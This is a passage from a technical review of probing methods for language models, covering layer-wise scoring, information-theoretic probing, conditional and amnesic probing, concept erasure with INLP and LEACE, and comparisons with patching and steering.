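where $P(c \mid A)$ is the share of task A's examples with context length $c$. In the table's example it is −1, so B comes one layer earlier. On the real tasks, the adjustment made one difference between expected layers more than 50 times as large and shrank another by 86%. The first figure sounds more dramatic than it is. The change was 1.24 layers, so the original difference must have been only about 0.02. The second change was 0.73 layers. For some pairs of tasks, the order reversed.

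Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orderings of the seven tasks by choosing the context lengths for each task separately. That is a lot for a supposedly fixed pipeline, but the data still rule out 96% of the 5,040 possible orderings. Many of the 196 require test sets that no ordinary corpus would supply, such as one with only long dependencies.

Whether to hold context length fixed depends on the question. To find out how many blocks BERT needs before typical coreference links in news text become readable, a researcher should use the corpus's own mix of lengths. Testing the claim that BERT handles syntax before semantics requires comparing tasks at equal lengths, because differences in length alone could otherwise produce the order. For comparing several tasks, Slobodkin and colleagues recommend showing the expected layer separately for each range of lengths. This avoids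 having to choose a common distribution and would make the pattern in the table immediately visible.

The same concern applies to *Derivational Probing*, which found that BERT assembles small phrases before it attaches them to the main verb. In "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", the link from "senators" to "avoid" spans five words, while "spicy" and "dishes" are neighbours. The paper compares the two kinds of structure without matching links by length, so the bottom-up order may partly reflect BERT building shorter links before longer ones. Distance does not always have this effect, since GPT-2 showed similar expected layers for both kinds of structure.

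### The pipeline order reexamined

Niu and colleagues asked how well the published figures for BERT-large support the pipeline order. They numbered the eight edge-probing tasks by their place in the pipeline and correlated these numbers with three measures.

| Measure | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Center of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
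| Concentration of the differential scores (KL divergence) | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The expected layer follows the pipeline closely, but the center of gravity hardly does. This may be partly because the mixing weights for proto-roles and relations are nearly uniform, which puts their centers of gravity near layer 12 wherever the tasks belong in the pipeline.

The third correlation is the most awkward for the pipeline account. Tasks later in the pipeline have more evenly spread differential scores, and this evenness could raise the expected layer without any move to deeper layers. Suppose a task makes part of its gain at layer 1 and the rest in equal steps over all 24 layers. If the part at layer 1 is 80%, the expected layer is

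$$0.8\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot 12.5 = 3.3,$$

and if it is 20%, the expected layer is 10.2. The second task seems to come seven layers later, although both gain the most at layer 1 and neither favours any deeper layer.

The differential scores of the real tasks partly follow this shape, peaking within the first four layers for all eight tasks and at layer 1 for six. Niu and colleagues consider the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive. They argue that it fits equally well with "stripes" of surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

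This rival reading explains the high expected layers of the semantic tasks at least as well as the pipeline does, but the differential scores do not establish it either. They measure what each layer adds to the layers below it, so a small score in a high layer doesn't show how much information that layer holds. The reanalysis does undermine the inference that a task with a higher expected layer belongs to a later stage of processing.

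Niu and colleagues also reexamined a 2019 study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which had used single-layer probes on ten tasks and placed surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The rank correlation between each task's best-scoring layer and this order was 0.60, but only 0.27 without the two surface tasks. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked between layers 6 and 9. For the tense of the main verb, accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11, so the position of the peak means little.

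*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), which probes language models for analogies, cites the reanalysis as showing that layer effects may be artefacts of token position and training. It also cites a 2024 study that found grammatical features distributed throughout GPT-2's layers and varying with sentence complexity.

### Averaging layer numbers

Niu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that averaging layer numbers is a statistical fallacy, because the numbers are ordinal and give an order but no distances. They call the expected layer a "layer torque" because it multiplies each gain by its distance from the bottom of the model, as torque multiplies a force by its distance from a pivot.

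Layer numbers can be averaged, because each is a count of blocks. An expected layer of 6 means that the gains, weighted by size, came after six blocks on average. The objection to averaging does apply if "deeper" means "after more processing", because one block may transform the hidden states much more than another.

The order of two tasks can depend on how the researcher measures depth. Suppose task A makes its whole gain at layer 5, while task B makes half at layer 1 and half at layer 10. Their expected layers are 5 and 5.5, so B seems later. But if early layers change the hidden state more than late ones, the square root of the layer number might be a better measure of depth. The averages are then 2.24 for A and 2.08 for B, so A seems later.

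There is a way to tell when this can't happen. Let $x_\ell$ be any measure of depth that starts at zero and increases with every layer. The expected depth is

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (x_{\ell+1} - x_\ell)\,\frac{S(L) - S(\ell)}{S(L) - S(0)}.$$

The fraction is the share of the total gain still missing after layer $\ell$. If task A's missing share is never larger than task B's, A comes no later than B on every such measure. If the two curves cross, as in the example, A comes first on some measures of depth and B on others. Plotting the curves therefore shows which pairs of tasks the objection applies to.

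Niu and colleagues prefer a measure that uses only ranks. For each task, they ranked the 24 layers by differential score and used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how steadily the gains shrank with depth. The correlation was 0.66 for part-of-speech tagging, 0.43 for coreference, 0.33 for semantic roles and 0.26 for relations. All eight tasks had positive values, so the gains tended to shrink with depth even on the most semantic tasks. The values still correlated strongly with pipeline order (−0.793), although coreference and semantic roles were swapped relative to that order.

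The rank measure ignores the size of the gains, so a gain of 20 points counts no more than one slightly above average. Niu and colleagues had to take the ranks from unlabelled histograms because the original paper doesn't give the scores. Their correlations also treat the pipeline positions 1 to 8 as evenly spaced, which is harder to justify than treating layers as evenly spaced.

### Higher scores without more information

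A rise in the cumulative score usually doesn't mean that the new layer contains additional information in the information-theoretic sense. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) describes probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. No computation on a variable can increase its mutual information with anything else, a result known as the data-processing inequality.

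Let $X$ be a sentence, $Y$ a property of it and $\mathrm{BERT}(X)$ the vectors BERT computes. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives exactly the same vector to two tokens in different sentences or positions. Sentences are countable and the possible vectors are not, so an exact match would be an extraordinary coincidence. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from the vectors, and applying the inequality in both directions gives

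$$I(Y; X) \;\ge\; I(Y; \mathrm{BERT}(X)) \;\ge\; I\big(Y; \mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(X))\big) = I(Y; X).$$

The first and last terms are equal, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. Even one token's vector contains all of this information, because under the same assumption it identifies the whole sentence.

For cumulative scoring, the consequence is severe. A token's layer 0 vector contains no information about the surrounding words, so layer 1 can add information by bringing in the context. If the layer 1 vectors are already unique to their sentences, no later layer can add any more. To see what the later gains measure, let the score be the probe's negative log loss, and let $m_\ell$ be the mixed vector of layers 0 to $\ell$. The score is then

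$$S(\ell) = -H(Y \mid m_\ell) - D_\ell,$$

where $H(Y \mid m_\ell)$ is the uncertainty that would remain with a perfect probe, and $D_\ell$ is the extra loss because the trained probe is imperfect. The differential score is

$$\Delta(\ell) = \big[H(Y \mid m_{\ell-1}) - H(Y \mid m_\ell)\big] + \big[D_{\ell-1} - D_\ell\big].$$

From layer 2 on, the first bracket is zero, so the entire gain comes from the second. The model has put the information into a form that this probe can use with fewer errors. With a perfect probe, every task that depends on context would have an expected layer of 1. These tasks differ in expected layer only because the probe is limited, and a stronger probe could change the differences.

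The formula also allows negative scores, since $D_\ell$ can be larger than $D_{\ell-1}$. Pimentel and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. They used part-of-speech tags in 11 languages and chose the best of 50 MLP probes for each estimate. In theory, BERT can't contain less information about the tags than word identity does, but its estimated advantage over fastText was negative in six languages, from almost zero in Telugu to −4.2% of the total uncertainty in Turkish. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set.

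They conclude that researchers estimating mutual information should always use the most accurate probe available. They also acknowledge that a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and not about BERT, and recommend that future work define how easy information is to extract.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reject mutual information as the goal. Mutual information ignores the effort of decryption, so an encrypted document has as much of it with the document's topic as the readable version does, even though the readable version is more useful. BERT can similarly make the information in a sentence easier to use.

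They use a measure called V-information, which limits the reader to a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R).$$

Here $R$ is the representation, $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the correct label, and the infimum corresponds to the best probe in the family. Computation can increase V-information by making a property easier to predict with these probes. A differential score can therefore be interpreted as a gain in usable information, provided the researcher specifies the probe family.

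V-information assumes enough data to find the best probe in the family. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, drop that assumption and measure how well a learner predicts after seeing a given amount of data. By this measure, extra input can make predictions worse. Suppose two coin flips are independent, but the learner starts with the belief that they match two times out of three. Without seeing the first flip, it assigns probability one half to each outcome of the second, for an average loss of 1 bit. Seeing the first flip raises the average loss to 1.085 bits. The learner would correct its belief with more data, and under suitable conditions the measure converges to V-information.

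In one set of experiments, BERT's vectors lowered the estimate when there was very little training data, because the probes overfitted. Overfitting can also make a differential score negative, in which case the score reflects the size of the training set more than the layer.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing to measure what a layer contributes beyond word identity. The usual method subtracts a layer 0 probe's score from the score of a probe on layer $\ell$, which penalises a layer for losing information that layer 0 already provides. For example, layer 0 alone might give 89% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, while a higher layer encodes only the cases where the word is ambiguous. A probe on the higher layer might then score 40%. The difference would be −49 points, even though the higher layer has exactly the information that layer 0 lacks.

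Conditional probing gives the probe both layers:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([h_0; h_\ell]) - \mathrm{Perf}([h_0; \mathbf{0}]),$$

where Perf is the probe's performance and $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros that keeps the input the same length. If the two layers together gave 98% accuracy, the result would be +9 points. With log loss as the measure of performance, the difference estimates the V-information that layer $\ell$ adds to layer 0.

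Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo with linear probes. The table gives the results in bits.

| Property | Usual difference, layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning on layer 0 halved the gap between the two layers. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1 had an advantage partly because word identity was easier to read there. In the 12-block RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the usual difference suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers, but the conditional scores showed that the part of this information not available at layer 0 persists into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment,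 conditioning did not change the trend across layers.

Cumulative scoring resembles conditional probing with a baseline that includes every lower layer, but it combines layers with a scalar mix instead of concatenating them. The two methods can give very different results for the same layer. If layer 10 still holds all the information that layer 3 computed from the context, its conditional score is high and its differential score is zero. Conditional probing is therefore better for finding which layers hold contextual information, while cumulative scoring is better for finding where the probe first gains access to it.

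### Gains over the previous layer

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) combined both ideas in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* by measuring what each layer adds to the one directly below it. They compared four measures, writing Acc for a probe's accuracy.

| Measure | Formula for layer $\ell$ |
|---|---|
| Global baselined | $\mathrm{Acc}(h_\ell) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_0)$ |
| Global conditional | $\mathrm{Acc}([h_\ell; h_0]) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_0)$ |
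| Local baselined | $\mathrm{Acc}(h_\ell) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_{\ell-1})$ |
| Local conditional | $\mathrm{Acc}([h_\ell; h_{\ell-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_{\ell-1})$ |

To compare tasks with different total gains, they also expressed each layer's local conditional gain $g_\ell$ as a share of the total, counting negative gains as zero:

$$\mathrm{EMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0, g_\ell)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \max(0, g_k)}.$$

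EMI stands for emergent information. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a local measure suits the pipeline idea better than a global one. In a traditional language-processing system, the part-of-speech tagger's position is the point where it adds the tags, no matter how long later programs use them.

They trained small MLP probes on seven 12-block BERT models, one each for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. The training data came from 1,000 sentences per language, and they averaged accuracy over ten random seeds. They chose two pairs of tasks with an expected order. A word's most frequent part of speech should be readable at an earlier layer than a less frequent one, which depends on context. The position of a word's parent in the grammatical tree should be readable at an earlier layer than that of its grandparent. The table gives the layer with the highest value, averaged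 over the seven models.

| Measure | Most frequent tag | Other tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Global baselined | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Global conditional | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Local baselined | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Local conditional | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

On the global measures, both pairs were in the expected order on average. For the tags, though, this held on the conditional measure only because of the Turkish model, in which the more frequent tags peaked at layer 3 and the less frequent ones at layer 11. In four of the other six languages, the less frequent tags peaked earlier. On the local measures, the less frequent tags came at earlier layers, and parents and grandparents came at about the same layer.

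The first three of the 12 layers accounted for about 76% of the emergent information for both kinds of tag, 67% for parents and 61% for grandparents, compared with the 25% expected if every layer had contributed equally. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the features that contribute most to these tasks are surprisingly shallow, since the biggest improvement comes as soon as the model has any access to context.

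The shares for parents and grandparents fit the expected order in five of the seven languages. But the shares varied a lot between models. For parents, the first three layers contributed 79% in Czech and only 27% in Hebrew. Kunz and Kuhlmann do not attribute these differences to the languages themselves, because the models also differed in training data and, in some cases, training settings.

Unlike cumulative scoring, the local measures can credit a layer for information that an earlier layer already made readable. Suppose single-layer accuracy runs 60%, 80%, 70%, 80% from layer 0 to layer 3, because layer 2 obscures something that layer 3 makes readable again. The local measures count the recovery at layer 3 as a new gain and give it a third of the total. A cumulative probe still has access to layer 1, so it would give layer 3 no credit. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that information can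 skip layers through the residual stream and that EMI ignores losses, which they suggest tracking by applying the local measures in reverse order. Setting negative gains to zero also exaggerates the share of layers where only noise changes the score. That bias would tend to even out the shares, so it can't explain why the early layers dominate.

### How researchers extract the vectors

A layer profile also depends on the probe's input vectors. *Where meaning lives* probed for properties such as a word's frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. It obtained the word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 natural sentences containing the word.

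The profiles varied more across layers and peaked later with isolated words than with either kind of context, where they stayed at 80–90% of their peak through much of the network. The choice of method changed the results about as much as the choice of model did. A researcher who used only isolated words could therefore report a clear location that disappears when the words appear in sentences.

The study summarises each profile with a center of mass, an average of the layers' relative depths weighted by how far each layer's score exceeds the worst layer's. Subtracting the worst score stops a high but flat profile from pulling the average toward the middle, but it also magnifies small differences. If three layers score 0.50, 0.52 and 0.51, the average depends entirely on the excesses of 0.02 and 0.01.

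The order of the properties was more stable. With vectors averaged over 50 sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' centers of mass was above 0.30, and it exceeded 0.70 for some pairs of models of the same type. Frequency and other lexical properties had earlier centers of mass than emotional and sensory properties. Each probe in this study used a single layer, but a cumulative probe would use the same vectors, so the extraction method could shift its expected layer too.

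Probe accuracy also depends on which vector within a block is used. In the smallest Llama 3 model that Odonnat and colleagues tested, the ordinary hidden state at 60% depth did worse than the last hidden state, but the normalised vector entering the MLP of the same block did 2.0 percentage points better. Testing only the ordinary hidden states would suggest that the useful information is nearer the end of the model, while the result for the MLP input suggests that it is already available at 60% depth.

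## Whether the model uses the information that a probe finds

Suppose a researcher has dealt with every problem so far. The mixing weights are stable, the layers share a scale, and the differential scores come from comparable test sets. The layer profile would still describe the probe, and a conclusion about the model takes a further argument:

1. The probe draws on layer $\ell$ to predict a property.
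2. Layer $\ell$ therefore contains the property in a form that the probe can read.
3. The model therefore uses the property at layer $\ell$.

The third step also requires that some later part of the model uses the same information and that the output depends on it. Training a probe can't show this, because the researcher freezes the model before fitting the mixing weights. The model therefore gives the same output whatever those weights are.

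A model can even carry a property through every layer without using it. Suppose block 1 writes a property $y$, which is +1 or −1, along a direction $u$ of length 1, and no other block writes along $u$. From layer 1 onwards,

$$h_\ell = g_\ell + y\,u, \qquad u^\top g_\ell = 0.$$

Suppose also that every later block, and the final step that turns the last hidden state into a prediction, multiplies its input by a matrix $M$ with $Mu = 0$. Leaving normalisation aside, $M h_\ell = M g_\ell$, so flipping $y$ in the residual stream would not change the output. But $u^\top h_\ell = y$, so a linear probe predicts $y$ perfectly at every layer from 1 up. A scalar mix can put most of its weight on layer 3 or layer 20 and predict equally well. Cumulative scoring attributes the whole gain to layer 1, so the expected layer is exactly 1 even though the model never uses $y$.

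### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode properties that are useless for their task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained another version on equally many pairs from the full dataset, then probed both versions for tense on separate sentences. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

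The table gives probe accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense dropped to about 63% but was again nearly the same in both versions.

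In a synthetic test, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have enough capacity. The study did not test transformers, but a transformer's residual stream makes it even easier to keep such information.

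### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a model uses a property, a researcher can remove the property and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the 12-block BERT and its original task of predicting words. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect hidden states from one layer and train a linear classifier to predict the property.
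2. Project the hidden states so that they lose the directions the classifier uses. For a single direction $\theta$, the projection is $P = I - \theta\theta^\top / \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run BERT again, apply the combined projection at that layer, and let the rest of the model continue from the altered hidden states.
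5. Compare word-prediction accuracy with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The random control in step 5 is necessary because any large change to the hidden states can damage predictions. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the output step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property can explain the damage.

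The table shows the results for the last layer, with the word itself visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
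| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe can find phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, yet removing this information did not harm the model's output. This shows that a property a probe can find can be irrelevant to the output at that layer. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09, though six are too few to estimate a correlation well. The dependency result is much weaker evidence of use, because removing dependency information took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much harm.

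### Removing a property layer by layer

Elazar and colleagues then applied the procedure at each layer and measured how much more it reduced word-prediction accuracy than random removal did. With the word visible, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags had the largest effect at layer 11, a drop of 41.0 percentage points, although a probe could predict the tags with more than 80% accuracy at every layer. The pipeline ordering places part-of-speech information in the lower layers, so the two methods give different results. Their results are closer for named entities, where the upper layers mattered most and the drop was also largest at layer 11, at 31.1 points. At some layers, removing a property improved word prediction.

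When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in most of BERT's training, the layer profile changed. Part of speech now mattered most around layer 3, as the pipeline ordering would suggest, but also at layer 12. Named entities peaked at layer 4, the start of a phrase at layers 5 and 7, and the end of a phrase at layer 6. Probing studies usually leave the word visible, so their layer profiles may not apply to the task BERT was trained on.

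Later layers can also rebuild what the researcher removes. With the word visible, removing part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy at later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for removal at higher layers. The peak at layer 11 may therefore partly reflect how few layers remained to rebuild the tags. With the word masked, removal was hard to undo at the lower layers instead. After removal at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42%, close to the 32% from always guessing the most common tag. In both settings, removal tended to do the most damage where BERT could not rebuild the tags, which is not necessarily where it uses them.

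*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that BERT can't solve without information about grammatical number. With the verb masked in "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", BERT must choose "goes" over "go", which depends on "boy" being singular. A linear probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly from the noun's hidden state at every layer. But removing number from that hidden state hurt BERT's choice of verb only up to layer 8, while removing it from the hidden state at the verb's position hurt only after layer 9.

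In the top layers, the noun's hidden state still contains its number, but BERT's choice of verb no longer depends on it. A probe on the noun would score these layers as highly as the layers where the choice does depend on it. General damage to the hidden state is an unlikely explanation, because removing from it the directions that encode number in verbs did not hurt BERT's choice. Lasri and colleagues conclude that a property must be extractable for the model to use it, but that the model may not use a property that is extractable.

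### Removing too much or too little

Removal experiments rely on a probe to find the property, so the probe's mistakes affect the results. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use other features even when the property's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy. This can happen when the property correlates with the model's task, because adding the task's features widens the margin between the two classes.

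To see the consequence, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a task feature and the property, and the model's answer is the sign of the task feature alone. A probe for the property learns the direction (0.6, 0.8), which leans partly toward the task feature. Projecting out that direction changes two inputs as follows:

$$(1,\,2) \to (-0.32,\,0.24), \qquad (1,\,-2) \to (1.6,\,-1.2).$$

The model gave both inputs the same answer before the removal. It now gets the first one wrong, and amnesic probing would count that error as evidence that the model used the property. In a hidden state with hundreds of dimensions, the random control would probably not reveal the problem, because removing a few random directions rarely removes much of the task feature. Returning the labels is a better but imperfect check, since a label that correlates with the task can make up for some of the damage.

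INLP can also remove too little, because information that no linear classifier can read may survive. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both faults in BERT with a separate set of probes. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how well it preserves another property. On scales from 0 to 1, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity at the last layer. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers to switch the property to its opposite value, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

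Canby and colleagues suggest that the low completeness may come partly from the test. No English noun lacks grammatical number, so a hidden state with number removed is unlike anything in the probes' training data. Their layer results are a more serious problem for anyone using removal to locate a property. No method was reliable at every layer; nonlinear interventions worked best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. A layer profile from a single method therefore reflects both what the model uses and where the method works well.

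### Better erasure

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for removing everything that a linear classifier can read. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every label. The method meets this condition with

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean hidden state, $W$ rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, $P$ projects onto the directions that vary with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear maps with an added constant that meet the condition, this one changes the hidden states least on average. To stop later layers from passing on a rebuilt version of the property, a procedure called concept scrubbing applies the method at every layer in turn.

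In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the last-layer experiment with INLP, LEACE and mean projection. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average of that label's examples to the average of the rest. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

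| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dependency label | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the results are not evidence that BERT uses those two. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, but the effects were much smaller. Removing dependency labels lowered performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original study, so most of the original damage probably had nothing to do with dependencies.

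Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the layer-by-layer experiment, so the evidence for the peaks at layers 3 and 11 still depends on INLP. The part-of-speech peaks are somewhat more reliable than they might seem, because they concern the 12 coarse tags, the only property for which INLP passed the random control in the new study.

LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers cannot recover the removed information, but researchers can test whether the removal harms the model in other ways. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE to remove syntactic information from translation models. Afterwards, probes could recover almost none of that information, while accuracy on word-to-word translation fell only slightly.

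### Comparing probe profiles with interventions

Recent studies compare the layers where a probe can read information with the layers where the model uses it. Besides removing information, they use activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from a different input, and steering, which adds a vector along a chosen direction. Because they use single-layer probes, these studies test whether the model uses the information a probe can read, but they don't directly test mixing weights or differential scores.

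*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) studies whether language models identify who is to leave in "John promised Mary to leave". *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) examines emotion in models that process text, sound and images. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) covers speakers' age and gender in speech models, and *It's How You Ask* (2026) covers gender-associated language in prompts.

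| Model and property | Best layer for the probe | Most effective layer for the intervention |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B, who is to leave | 7 | 9 (patching) |
| Qwen3-0.6B base, who is to leave | 18 | 18–20 (patching) |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct, who is to leave | 16 | 26 (patching) |
| Qwen3-14B instruct, who is to leave | 17 | 27 (patching) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, emotion | 27 | 20 (steering) |
| HuBERT, speaker's age | 13 | 12 (steering) |
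| Whisper, speaker's gender | 9 | 23 (steering) |
| 28-layer language model, gendered language | 5 | 0–7 (patching) |

The layers roughly match in four of the eight rows. Lu and colleagues infer that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, shifts the usable form of the information later by about ten layers. They had only 48 test sentences. They also patched only from the probe's best layer upwards, so they could not have found an earlier peak. The match for gendered language is also loose, because patching had about the same effect at any of the first eight layers.

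Wang and colleagues report that steering was about 26 times as effective in the middle-to-late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni as at the probe's best layer, but that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the measured probability of joy by 0.15, compared with 0.02 at layer 27, the probe's best layer. The 95% confidence interval for layer 18 just included zero. In MiniCPM-o, another model they tested, the probe peaked at an earlier layer than steering did.

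Comparing peaks is also unreliable. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that the two peaks for moral content were in different parts of a 7-billion-parameter model, but does not count this as a result, partly because the probe's peak moved with the random seed. Rank correlations over all layers use more of the data. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, the correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.64 for age in HuBERT and almost exactly zero for gender in Whisper.

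Probes are more useful for quickly finding a layer where steering works. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) picks the layer where the hidden states of two classes are furthest apart relative to their spread. Steering at that layer achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. Trying the top three layers by the same measure raised the median to 97%, with 15 test runs instead of 110.

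When a probe is nearly perfect at every layer, its accuracy can't be used to distinguish between layers or even between models. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes scored 1.000 at every layer of Chameleon-7B and at least 0.999 at every layer of BAGEL, another model trained on text and images. Changing one direction at layer 5 had a selective effect of 33 percentage points on Chameleon's behaviour, while the same kind of change in BAGEL had no significant effect.

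A model can also use information that probes detect only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens for the objects changed the model's count, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same tokens, but patching them had little effect. Dropping the layers with low probe scores would therefore have removed the middle layers, where the tokens had more effect on the model's count.

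Even within one layer, a probe may combine information that the model uses with information that it does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits hidden states into many separate features and compares the features a probe relies on with the features that affect the model's output. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often.

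An intervention that doesn't change the model's behavior is harder to interpret than one that does. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that late layers represent the size of numbers in an orderly way, but that changing this representation did not affect how the model compared numbers. The intervention changed the representation along only one direction, so the model may still use size information from the late layers in some other form.

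Later layers can also undo a change made by steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the researchers steered at layer 9 because probe accuracy was high there, but this did not alter the model's behaviour. Probes on the following layers detected the change at first, but it disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered a range of layers together, the change lasted through to the output.
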